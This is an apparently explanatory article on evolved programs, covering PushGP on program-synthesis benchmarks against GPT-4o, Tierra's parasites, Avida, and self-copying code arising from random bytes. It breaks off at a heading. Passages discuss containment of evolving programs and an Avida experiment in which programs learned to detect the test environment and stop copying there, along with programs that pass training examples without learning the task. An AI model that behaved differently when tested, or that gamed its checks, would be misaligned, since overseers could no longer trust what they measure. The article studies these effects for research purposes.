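PushGP is the genetic programming system that evolves Push programs. Researchers usually test it on the exercises in the first and second Program Synthesis Benchmark suites (PSB1 and PSB2). For each exercise, PushGP receives examples of inputs with their correct outputs but no description of the task. A run succeeds only if its final program also gives the right answer for every input in a separate test set.

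PSB1, published in 2015, contains 29 exercises of the kind found in beginners' textbooks. Helmuth and Kelly (2021), in *PSB2*, report that PushGP initially solved 22 of them, with an average of 23 successful runs out of 100. By 2021 the best results covered 25 exercises and averaged 42 successes. Some of the gains were large:

| PSB1 exercise | Successes in 100 runs, first results | Best results by 2021 |
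|---|---|---|
| Double Letters | 6 | 50 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 51 | 100 |
| Syllables | 18 | 64 |
| Vector Average | 16 | 97 |
| X-Word Lines | 8 | 91 |

On exercises with a true-or-false answer, evolved programs often passed all the training examples and then failed on new ones. This happened with very different representations. Helmuth and Kelly explain that a program can more easily be right for the wrong reason when there are only two possible answers. Passing the examples without learning the task is a mild form of specification gaming, which the test set is meant to detect.

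Helmuth and Kelly designed PSB2 to be harder than PSB1. They chose 25 exercises from programming websites and university courses, excluding any that PushGP solved in more than 60% of runs. PushGP initially solved 13, with an average of 10 successes per 100 runs. Part of the drop from PSB1 came from excluding the easiest candidates.

### Choosing parents by lexicase selection

Lexicase selection accounts for some of the later progress. Most selection methods add up a program's errors, which can hide that it handles one kind of input perfectly. Lexicase selection instead applies the fitness cases one at a time, in a new random order for each parent. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then filters those by the second case, and so on until one program remains. If several survive every case, it picks one at random.

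| Program | Error on case 1 | Error on case 2 | Error on case 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

Program B has the lowest total, so tournament selection would favour it. Lexicase selection never chooses B from this group. It picks A when case 1 comes first and C otherwise. A and C each contain code that solves part of the task, and their descendants may combine it.

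Variants of lexicase selection outperformed all the other methods when PushGP was run with 21 selection methods on 12 PSB1 exercises. The best was down-sampled lexicase, which evaluates each generation on a random subset of the cases. Using a quarter of the cases allows four times as many generations for the same number of program executions. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that down-sampling raised the number of PSB2 exercises solved from 13 to 17.

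### PushGP and language models on the same tasks

Hernandez and colleagues compared PushGP with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They attempted each task 100 times with PushGP and 100 times with each of three kinds of GPT-4o prompt, which contained only examples, only a description, or both. GPT-4o wrote Python functions. The table shows how many attempts succeeded on some of the tasks when up to 200 examples were available.

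| Task | PushGP | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz: replace multiples of 3 and 5 with words | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle Character: return the middle of a text | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Fuel Cost: divide, round, subtract and add up a list | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Coin Sums: make an amount with the fewest coins | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GCD: find the greatest common divisor | 14 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
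| Basement: find where a running total turns negative | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Spin Words: reverse every long word | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Vector Distance: find the distance between two points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PushGP solved 17 of the 25 tasks at least once in 100 attempts. GPT-4o solved 15 when given examples, 13 when given descriptions and 18 when given both. Together the two systems solved 23. PushGP solved five that GPT-4o did not, but in four of those it succeeded so rarely that the difference was not statistically significant. Counting a task as solved after a single success therefore makes PushGP look more dependable than it is.

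When Hernandez and colleagues reduced the number of examples to 50, the number of tasks PushGP solved fell to 14, the same number GPT-4o solved with examples alone. The totals for prompts with descriptions stayed the same. A written description gives GPT-4o information that PushGP never receives, so the examples-only comparison is the fairest test of learning from data. GPT-4o's training data may still have included similar exercises and solutions, though, since many of the tasks come from public websites.

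GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to what current language models can do on PSB2. Language-model systems can also use test cases to select programs. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SEIDR, a system that ranks candidate programs on PSB2's training examples and keeps the test examples for the final assessment.

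### Why people rarely evolve software

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy observed that nobody was evolving nontrivial software from scratch without human help. He considered several explanations and concluded that the main obstacle was the amount of computation required, at least for the methods then in use.

The PSB2 results are consistent with his argument. Hernandez and colleagues evolved 1,000 programs at a time for up to 1,200 generations, testing them on 50 of the 200 examples each generation. A full run therefore executes programs about 60 million times. PushGP solved Basement once in 100 runs, so that success took nearly 6 billion executions. A programmer could write the function in a few lines. People also chose the instructions and supplied the examples, so even these small programs needed human help to evolve.

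Better methods raised the success rate on two PSB1 exercises, Vector Average and X-Word Lines, from below 20% to above 90%, so the effort needed to evolve a program is not fixed. Evolution can also do very well on specialised problems. Spector reports that PushGP and another system found certain algebraic expressions that were several orders of magnitude smaller than those from earlier methods, or took far less time to find. The work won a gold medal in 2008 in the Humies, an annual competition for results that rival human work. However, neither result comes close to evolving general software, which was the subject of Yampolskiy's argument.

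Language models avoid much of the search by learning from programs that people have already written. Their success makes Yampolskiy's claim about evolving software from scratch less important in practice, without refuting it. Hernandez and colleagues' cost comparison also omits the expensive training that GPT-4o's quick answers depend on.

The search remains difficult even when every program is guaranteed to run, because a program that runs safely may still produce nothing that the evaluator can score. According to the project page for *Zyme*, another language designed for evolution, any sequence of bytes is a valid program, yet in several early trials only about 3% of mutated programs still returned output in a usable format. Later generations reached as much as 60%.

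### Simplifying programs by deleting code

Push programs are hard to read because the stacks connect instructions that may be far apart. Spector and colleagues warn that rearranging the EXEC stack can create "execution spaghetti", which people struggle to understand and may find hard to edit safely. Hernandez and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons, which found that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on a language model, produced more user-friendly code than genetic programming.

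PushGP can remove much of the clutter automatically. A simplifier deletes a randomly chosen piece of code and runs the program again on the training examples. It keeps the shorter version if the errors are unchanged and restores the piece otherwise, then tries another deletion.

If only the final integer matters in the program traced above, the simplifier can delete `INTEGER.+`, both floating-point numbers, `FLOAT.*` and the inner parentheses. This leaves `( 5 4 INTEGER.- )`, which has four points instead of nine and still returns 1. Deletion alone cannot reduce it to `( 1 )`, because the number 1 does not appear in the program.

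The method can also get stuck when several items must be removed together. For example, `1 INTEGER.+ 1 INTEGER.-` adds 1 to a number and then subtracts it again. Removing all four items is safe, but removing any one of them changes the result. A simplifier that sometimes deletes several items at once can remove such sequences, although it needs more attempts to find the right combination.

Shorter programs can also work better on new inputs. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) describes PushGP experiments in which researchers simplified every solution before the final test, and cites earlier work showing that simplification significantly raises the proportion that pass. A deletion that changes nothing on the training examples can still improve or worsen the answers on other inputs, as with untested branches in expression trees, so the simplified program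 needs its own test on unseen inputs.

People who want readable code can also choose a different output language. Helmuth and Kelly mention code-building genetic programming, which borrows ideas from Push but assembles programs in an ordinary language. It has solved some PSB1 exercises in Python. A Python programmer can read these solutions without learning how Push uses its stacks, though evolved Python can still contain needless steps.

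### Programs that build their own offspring

In PushGP, the experimenter's software creates each child by mutation or crossover. In autoconstructive evolution, each program runs its own code to construct a child, so the method of producing offspring can evolve along with the ability to solve the task. Spector created Push partly for these experiments. Its CODE stack makes them straightforward because a system can treat the code left there at the end of a run as the program's child.

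A Push 3.0 interpreter normally puts a copy of the whole program on the CODE stack before running it, so a program with no code-manipulating instructions leaves an exact copy of itself there. For example, `( 5 4 INTEGER.- )` would reproduce perfectly, though none of its instructions concern reproduction.

By contrast, `( 5 CODE.RAND CODE.APPEND )` generates up to five points of random code and joins them to the copy. The child differs from its parent but inherits the instructions that made the change. If a later mutation replaces the 5 with a 10, the descendants will add larger pieces of random code, so the amount of variation is itself heritable.

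A moderately successful program that copies itself exactly could fill the population with identical children. With no outside source of mutation, the search would then stop, so experimenters had to forbid exact copying. This rule ensures that children differ from their parents, but the difference may not be useful. For example, a program could satisfy the rule by adding an instruction that the interpreter always skips.

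These programs control how their children are made, but they remain inside the interpreter, and the experimenter's evaluator still determines which of them survive. Self-copying has also arisen from random code in a stack language resembling Forth, without an experimenter providing for it.

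## Tierra and Avida: self-copying programs on a virtual computer

Unlike PushGP, Tierra has no evaluator to decide which programs survive. Tom Ray, who wrote it while he was an ecologist at the University of Delaware, put one self-copying program into a simulated memory and let its imperfect copies compete for space and processor time. Programs that copy themselves quickly and with few errors tend to leave more descendants.

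### The virtual processor and its instructions

Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, gives each program its own virtual processor, which consists of:

- two address registers, `ax` and `bx`, for positions in memory
- two number registers, `cx` and `dx`
- a flag that records errors
- a stack of ten numbers, with a pointer to its top
- an instruction pointer, which holds the position of the next instruction

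The processors take turns, each running for a short slice of time. All the programs share one memory, which Ray called the soup. It usually had room for about 60,000 instructions.

Tierra's machine language has 32 instructions, each five bits long. Every five-bit value is a valid instruction, so flipping any bit of an instruction produces another valid one. Most machine languages have far more possible instructions because they put numbers, such as memory addresses, inside them. Ray puts the total at 2³² for processors with 32-bit instructions, and about 10¹¹ for some versions of Redcode, the language of the earlier programming game Core War. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program that needs the number 4 has to build it by setting `cx` to 0, flipping the lowest bit to get 1, and shifting the bits left twice.

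Jumps find their targets by matching patterns of instructions instead of using numeric addresses. Two instructions, `nop_0` and `nop_1`, do nothing when they run and serve as labels. A jump followed by the pattern 0001 searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and execution continues just after it. If there is no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the processor ignores the jump and records an error. Ray calls this addressing by template, an idea he borrowed from molecules that bind where their shapes fit.

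Templates make programs less fragile. If a mutation inserts an instruction into a program, everything after it shifts by one place. A jump to a fixed position would then land on the wrong instruction, but a search for 1110 still finds its label. But the search can also run past the end of the program into a neighbour's code, so a reader can't always tell what a program will do from its text alone.

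A program can write only to its own block of memory and to one other block it has reserved for a child, but it can read and run code anywhere in the soup.

When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. Errors move a program up the queue, so faulty programs are usually removed early, but the others also reach the top eventually as they age. The reaper frees a removed program's memory without erasing the code in it.

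Tierra introduces errors deliberately. It flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions that the processors execute, and it flips a bit in about one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. At that rate, between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of an 80-instruction program contain a copying error. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding 2 instead of 1.

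### How the ancestor copies itself

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, and 48 of them are the `nop` instructions that make up its templates.

| Instructions | What they do |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Mark the beginning with the template 1111 |
| 4–8 | Build and store the number 4, the length of a template |
| 9–15 | Search backwards for 1111, then subtract 4 to get the address of the beginning |
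| 16–22 | Search forwards for the end marker, 1110, then subtract the beginning from the end to get the size, 80 |
| 23–27 | Mark the top of the main loop with 1101 and reserve 80 places for a child |
| 28–32 | Call the copying routine by searching for its label, 1100 |
| 33 | Give the child its own processor and give up the right to write to its memory |
| 34–39 | Jump back to 1101 to start another child |
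| 40–74 | The copying routine, which starts with the label 1100 |
| 75–79 | Mark the end with 1110, followed by a spacer |

When the copying routine starts, `bx` points to the parent's first instruction, `ax` to the first free place in the child's memory, and `cx` holds 80. The routine copies one instruction and subtracts 1 from `cx`. If `cx` is now 0, the routine ends. Otherwise it moves both pointers forward one place and repeats.

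Each pass through this loop takes ten steps, so copying takes up about 800 of the 839 steps needed to produce the first child. Each later child takes 813 because the ancestor doesn't measure itself again.

### Parasites, resistant hosts and shorter programs

Ray first ran Tierra on a laptop on 3 January 1990. Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, reports that Ray had written the ancestor only to test the simulator and expected to need years to produce any evolution, but he never had to write another ancestor. The laptop executed 12 million instructions an hour, and parasites typically appeared within the first few million.

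| Program | Size in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself and defeats the 45-instruction parasite |
| Later parasite | 51 | Can live off resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when similar programs are next to it |
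| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures their processors |
| Shortest independent program | 22 | Copies itself |

A single flipped bit can produce the 45-instruction parasite. If instruction 42 changes from `nop_0` to `nop_1`, the label of the copying routine changes from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the program. The program then finds this marker before the real one, calculates its size as 45 and leaves the copying routine out of its child.

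When this child searches for 1100, it finds the label only if a complete program is nearby. Its processor then runs the neighbour's copying routine. The registers still hold the parasite's own location and size, so the routine copies the parasite. The host loses nothing directly, but it now competes with a program that is quicker to copy. If hosts become scarce, most parasites can't find a copying routine and die out, and the hosts recover.

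According to Levy, resistant hosts no longer left a location and size in the registers after copying, so a parasite that had used their code no longer had its own location and size. The hosts had to measure themselves again before each copy, which took extra time. Ray (1994) explains in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* that parasites got round this defence by measuring themselves again too.

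Hyper-parasites take over the processors of parasites. When a parasite's processor enters a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's main loop instead of returning to the parasite's code. Code in that loop replaces the location and size in the parasite's registers with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

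None of these programs overwrites another's code. Ray had prevented programs from writing to each other's memory but let them read and execute it, and the parasites depend on that access. Write protection did not protect a program's processor once the processor was running another program's instructions.

Selection also made independent programs much shorter. Levy reports that Ray thought a program would need at least sixty-odd instructions to copy itself, but one run produced a working program with only 22. It makes its first copy in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions.

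The 22-instruction program is short enough to follow, but its order is odd. The instruction that releases the child comes near the start, so it fails the first time because no child exists yet. The program then measures its own length, reserves memory, copies itself and returns to the start, where the release succeeds. A programmer would probably put the release after the copying, but that would take another instruction or a different loop.

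Another program, found after 15 billion instructions had run, copied three instructions on each pass through its loop. This technique, which programmers call unrolling the loop, reduces the number of tests and jumps needed to copy the program. Ray describes the result as a "mixed up but functional style that no human would use".

The same program also exploited Tierra's rule for sharing time. In that run, a program's time slice equaled the size of its memory block. The program had only 36 instructions but reserved 72 places, which doubled its processor time. The counter that controlled copying therefore held 72, so the loop subtracted two for every instruction copied. The extra subtractions look pointless unless the reader knows how Tierra allocates time.

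Ray's software saved more than 29,000 types of self-copying program over several days of runs. According to Levy, Ray carefully examined only a small percentage of the more evolved ones.

### Why Ray simulated a computer

Ray originally planned to evolve programs in the memory of a real computer. Levy reports that he meant to isolate a PC, label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Someone could still have moved the programs to another machine through carelessness or sabotage, and natural selection would have favoured the ones that were hardest to remove. A year earlier, in November 1988, a student's self-copying program, the Internet Worm, had spread across computer networks.

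Ray took his plan to the artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos. Two of them, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, suggested that he simulate a computer inside the real one. The simulated computer's machine language would work nowhere else, so a program copied out of the simulation would not run.

Ray gives three reasons for his design. Programs in real machine code might evolve into something like viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because they would keep changing. A system built for one processor would go out of date with the hardware, whereas a virtual computer can run on new machines. Finally, ordinary machine code is brittle, meaning almost any random change stops a program from working.

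Ray acknowledges that the brittleness argument weakens the worry about viruses. If almost no altered program works, a dangerous one is unlikely to evolve. But researchers evolved real machine code later in the 1990s, so brittleness alone would have been a poor safeguard.

In *The Virtual Machine*, Ray (1996) also doubts that escaped programs would do well. They might spread to other computers of the same kind, but ordinary computers don't introduce copying errors or kill old processes to make room for new ones. He thinks the programs would probably stop evolving there, and perhaps stop reproducing, unless someone had modified those machines too.

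### Are the programs only data?

*The Virtual Machine* claims that Tierra provides "absolute security", because on any ordinary computer its programs are only data, like a text file. This is a strong argument about programs that leave the simulation. The number 26 means "copy an instruction" in Tierra because a routine in the simulator gives it that meaning, so without the simulator the ancestor is a file of 80 small numbers.

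Inside the simulation, those numbers determine which of the simulator's routines run and with what values, so they do control part of the host. Tierra's copy instruction writes to the position in `ax`, so the interpreter must enforce Ray's limits on every write to keep programs contained. A gap in that enforcement could let a program change the simulator's own data, such as the reaper's queue.

Evolution is good at finding such gaps because a program that benefits from one leaves more copies. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from a 1997 university tournament in which student programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player could output only the coordinates of its next move, but it still won many games by crashing its opponents. It chose a square extremely far away, and the opponents ran out of memory when they tried to enlarge their boards to include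 it.

A similar fault in Tierra would be more likely to crash the simulator than to let an evolved program run independently on the host. To do that, the program would have to place valid instructions for the real processor somewhere the processor would execute them. This is much harder than writing a stray number to the wrong address, though a fault in the interpreter could make it possible.

The argument also depends on the 32 instructions being unable to open a file or a network connection. They calculate, move values between registers and the stack, search for templates, jump, copy within the soup, reserve memory there and release children. The simulator itself saves successful programs to disk, but it treats them as data and assigns their names.

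Some of Ray's plans would have weakened these protections. He suggested translating parts of ordinary applications into Tierra's language, letting them evolve, and then translating them back into real machine code. That code would run outside the virtual machine, so someone would need to check it or sandbox it. Ray also considered building Tierra's processor in silicon, which he estimated would make it about a hundred times faster. Evolved programs could then run directly on that hardware, but on an ordinary PC they would still be only data.

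### Tierra on a network

Ray reports in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra's evolution always reached a permanent standstill after a long period of adaptation. He hoped that a larger and more varied environment would produce more complex programs, and proposed running Tierra on spare processor time from thousands of computers connected to the internet.

In *Containment*, Ray (1995) explains how he planned to keep the programs from reaching the rest of the network. If a program executed an instruction to communicate, the simulator, which does not evolve, would interpret the instruction and pass the information only to another computer running Tierra. Ray also planned hard limits on each program's traffic, and suggested charging programs for network use if the total load became a problem. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

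Ray compared Tierra to e-mail. People can write anything in a message, including something malicious, but he argued that messages cause no trouble on the network because they are only data. In 1999, the Melissa virus showed the limits of this comparison. It spread by e-mail in Word documents containing macros, small programs that did no harm until someone opened the document and Word ran them. Tierra's messages also reach a program that executes them, so their safety depends on how tightly that program confines them.

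Ray and his colleagues built a network version of Tierra that ran in the background at low priority and paused whenever someone was using the computer. Its programs could have several threads, which are separate processors working through the same code, and Ray compared these to the cells of an organism. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes an experiment that started with a program that grew to ten cells. Two cells each copied half of the program, and the other eight collected data about conditions on different machines. The program used the data to recommend where to send its child.

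This gave the programs more information about their hosts than the original plan suggested. *Containment* had said that they would not be able to sense the real machines or network. In the finished system, they received data about the participating computers, and their supply of processor time depended on whether people were using those computers. The simulator still controlled what the programs could do in response.

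In some descendants, two groups of cells split the sensory work that one group had done, which increased the number of cell types from two to three. Establishing this took considerable effort. Ray considers any machine code difficult to read, evolved machine code much more difficult, and evolved multithreaded code harder still. His group wrote software to compare which instructions each thread executed, but people still had to work out whether a difference mattered.

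### Avida: separate memory and rewards for logic

Avida, a later system for evolving self-copying programs, gives each program its own memory as well as its own virtual processor. A search for a template stays inside the program, so a program cannot find and use a neighbour's routine, as parasites do in Tierra. A reader can therefore also study one program without knowing what is beside it.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a version of Avida with 26 instructions, three registers and two stacks. The programs lived on a grid with 3,600 places. Each new program went into its parent's place or one of the eight around it, replacing any program already there.

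Programs earned extra processor time for computing any of nine logic functions, which combine 32-bit strings one position at a time. The hardest, EQU, gives a 1 wherever its two inputs match and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction was `nand`, which gives a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five `nand` operations, plus other instructions to move the values.

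| Function | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 16 |
| EQU | 32 |

The rewards multiply, but each function is rewarded only once in a program's life. A program that performs all nine gets 2²⁵, or about 33 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none. Unlike Tierra, this form of Avida checks the output for particular answers, although programs must still copy themselves to benefit.

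Lehman and colleagues report that some Avida programs unexpectedly doubled in length because a mutation had put a second copy instruction in the copying loop. The loop then copied two instructions before each check for whether it had finished. In a program of 51 instructions, for example, it would check after 50 and 52 but not 51. Avida's programs are circular, so copying would continue from the beginning and stop at 102, after two complete copies.

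### Reading a program by removing instructions

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that Lenski and colleagues ran with all nine rewards, but in none of another 50 where only EQU earned a reward. To find out how it arose, they traced the line of descent in one successful population from the original 50-instruction program to the most common program at the end. A child differed from its parent at 344 steps along this line, and EQU first appeared at step 111.

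The program at that step had 60 instructions. To map what each one contributed, Lenski and colleagues replaced them one at a time with an instruction that does nothing, restoring each before testing the next. PushGP's simplifier instead keeps its successful deletions, to make the program shorter.

EQU stopped working in 35 of the 60 tests, so it depended on 35 instructions. Of these, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions and three for copying. EQU had appeared after a single mutation, but that mutation completed a mechanism made largely of instructions that already had other uses.

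Lenski and colleagues used the line of descent to show that the ability to compute EQU depended on an earlier harmful mutation, which could not be seen from the program's text. The mutation, at step 110, destroyed the ability to compute NAND and more than halved the program's fitness. When they reversed it in the program that first computed EQU, that program could no longer compute EQU.

Counting the instructions a function needs by removing them one at a time can give too low a number. Suppose two instructions set the same register to zero. Removing either has no effect, so both appear unnecessary, but removing both breaks the program. Lenski and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a program that seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the shortest version people had written. They treat all their counts as minimum estimates.

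Testing every pair of instructions would expose that kind of redundancy, but a 60-instruction program has 1,770 pairs. The method shows which instructions matter but not how they work together, so a person still has to trace the values through the registers and stacks to understand the calculation.

### Programs that stopped copying during a test

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria, a co-author and one of Avida's developers. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Programs could also evolve to copy themselves faster, which would make the effect harder to isolate, so he tried to block those improvements.

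Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

This happened because the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs and copied quickly when they received others. They looked harmless in the test and then outcompeted the rest of the population. A mutation that linked copying to the inputs was enough, without any understanding of the test, because the system deleted fast mutants that lacked such a link.

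Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still increased. Some programs now performed the tasks that earned extra processor time for some inputs but not others. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. If it passed, it could earn the extra processor time later, and its exact copies were not tested because they contained no new mutation.

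A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented this, since the programs used only inputs they were supposed to read. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

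## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that instead filled simulated memories with random bytes and ran the bytes as programs. In several languages, self-copying programs (replicators) appeared and took over.

### BFF: program and data on one tape

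The main experiments use BFF, a variant of the deliberately minimal language Brainfuck. Brainfuck programs are separate from their data and have an input stream and an output stream. BFF has no streams and keeps program and data on one row of bytes, the tape, with two instructions that copy bytes from one place on it to another. A BFF program can therefore modify itself by overwriting its own instructions.

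The interpreter tracks three positions on the tape: an instruction pointer and two heads, head0 and head1. All three start at the first byte.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move head0 one place left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move head1 one place left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Subtract 1 from the byte at head0, or add 1 to it |
| `.` | Copy the byte at head0 to head1 |
| `,` | Copy the byte at head1 to head0 |
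| `[` | If the byte at head0 is 0, jump forwards to the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the byte at head0 is not 0, jump back to the matching `[` |

Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The other 246 do nothing when the instruction pointer reaches them, so any string of bytes is a program that runs. A random 64-byte program contains two or three instructions on average.

A run starts with a "soup" of 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every epoch, the software pairs programs at random and joins each pair into a 128-byte tape. It runs each tape from the first byte until the program stops or the interpreter has read 8,192 characters. Then it cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup. In most runs, random mutations also change a few bytes.

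There is no fitness function, and the number of programs never changes. A program can become more common only if running code copies it over another program.

### A replicator traced byte by byte

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues extracted a replicator from one of their runs and tidied it by grouping its instructions and replacing inactive bytes with spaces. The tidied version begins with `[[{.>]-]`, followed by 48 spaces and then the same eight characters in reverse order, `]-]>.{[[`.

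The inner loop, `[{.>]`, does the copying. On the first pass, `{` moves head1 left from position 0, which wraps it around to position 127, the last byte of the joined tape. Then `.` copies a byte there, and `>` moves head0 to the next byte.

| Pass | Byte copied from | Byte copied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 127 |
| 2 | 1 | 126 |
| 3 | 2 | 125 |
| 64 | 63 | 64 |

The two opening brackets take one step each and every pass of the loop takes four, so the copy is complete after 258 steps. The partner's 64 bytes then hold the replicator in reverse order, which is an exact copy because the replicator is a palindrome. The loop continues until the step limit, but it then only overwrites bytes with identical ones.

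The last eight characters of the replicator never run during this process. They are there to become the first eight characters of the copy.

The outer loop is needed when head0 reaches a zero, which ends the inner loop early. The `-` then changes the 0 to 255, and the outer `]` starts the copying again. In one run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced, the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355 and could not handle zeros. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a different family of replicators eventually took over.

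### How often replicators took over

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) had no reliable test for a single replicator, so they compressed the soup to detect when replicators had taken over. Their measure, high-order entropy, is the information in the soup's individual bytes minus its compressed size, both in bits per byte. Random bytes score about 0 because they hardly compress, while a soup full of copies compresses well and scores much higher.

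They ran 1,000 soups under each of four conditions:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one working replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

When a run was seeded with a replicator, the replicator took over within 128 epochs about 22% of the time. Dividing the 0.3% takeover rate in the short random runs by this 22% suggests that only about 1.4% of random soups contained a replicator at or near the start, far too few to explain takeovers in 40% of the long runs. Mutation can't be the main explanation either, since takeovers were at least as common without it.

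Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other. However, a takeover shows only that one replicator succeeded. Others may have appeared earlier and died out unnoticed, for example because they were second in a pair and the first program overwrote them.

### The same experiment in other languages

The language made a large difference:

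| Language | A short replicator | Result from random bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Forth variant | 1 byte | Takeover in almost all of 1,000 runs within 1,000 epochs |
| BFF | 16 active bytes in the example above | Takeover in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs |
| Intel 8080 machine code | 2 bytes, repeated | Replicators appeared |
| Zilog Z80 machine code | Repeated load and push instructions | Several generations of replicators |
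| RSUBLEQ4 | 25 bytes | No replicators |
| SUBLEQ | 60 bytes | No replicators |

Forth is a stack language, like Push. In this variant of Forth, the byte `0C` copies a byte from one program to the same position in its partner. When the stack is empty, it copies the first byte, so a program that starts with `0C` immediately copies that instruction into its partner. About 512 of the 131,072 programs in a random soup start with this byte. Replicators that copy whole programs soon develop from this self-copying instruction.

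Memory layout also affects whether replicators appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues adapted the same Forth instructions to a single long memory, without separate programs, and no replicators appeared. When they added a hand-written replicator, it filled the memory. A different set of Forth instructions produced replicators in this layout, typically after about 180 billion executed instructions.

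Those replicators tended to have a long inactive beginning and a short working end. Execution started at random positions, and starting in the middle of the working part usually caused an error. The inactive code made such a start less likely, so selection kept it.

The experiments emulated the 8080 and Z80, two processors from the 1970s. In 8080 code, `01` loads the next two bytes into a pair of registers, and `C5` pushes them onto the stack, which is part of memory. If memory contains `01 C5 01 C5`, the processor loads `C5 01` and pushes it, producing more of the same pattern. The bytes act as both instructions and data, so a reader has to know where execution starts to tell which is which.

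SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps if the result is zero or negative. RSUBLEQ4 is a modified version with shorter replicators. The table gives the lengths of the shortest replicators that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write by hand. Replicators often took over quickly when added to a soup, so both languages can support them. But none appeared from random bytes, even after billions of executions.

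This comparison was not fully controlled. For example, the Z80 programs were 16 bytes long and arranged on a grid, while the 8080 code ran in one long memory. BFF and Forth give the clearest contrast, because both ran in soups of paired programs with the same mutation rate. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the length of the shortest replicator matters but do not expect it to be the only factor.

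### The odds of finding a replicator by chance

The probability that 25 random bytes match one exact string is 256⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. If the hand-written 25-byte RSUBLEQ4 program were the only possible replicator, no realistic number of runs would find it by chance.

The figure of 10⁻⁶⁰ is a lower bound. The true odds may be much better because some bytes in a replicator may have no effect, others may allow several values, and completely different programs may also copy themselves.

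Avida's language had 26 instructions in these studies, so there are about 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested all of them and found 914 replicators. A random eight-instruction program therefore has about a one in 228 million chance of being a replicator, compared with a one in 209 billion chance of being any particular program. No program of seven instructions could replicate.

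For longer programs, testing every possibility is impractical. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested random samples instead:

| Program length | Probability of one exact program | Replicators found |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 6 in a billion |
| 15 | 6 × 10⁻²² | 58 in a billion |
| 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 106 in a billion |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 17 in 300 million |

The probability that random code matches one specific program falls extremely fast as the program gets longer, but self-copying programs do not become rarer at the same rate. At 15 instructions, they are about 10¹⁴ times as common as that probability would suggest.

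Adami and LaBar give the chance that a random program replicates as P = D⁻ᴵ, where D is the number of different instructions and I is the amount of information a replicator needs, measured in instructions. For programs 15 instructions long, I is about 5.1. The remaining length gives the program room to vary and still copy itself.

### Testing programs one at a time

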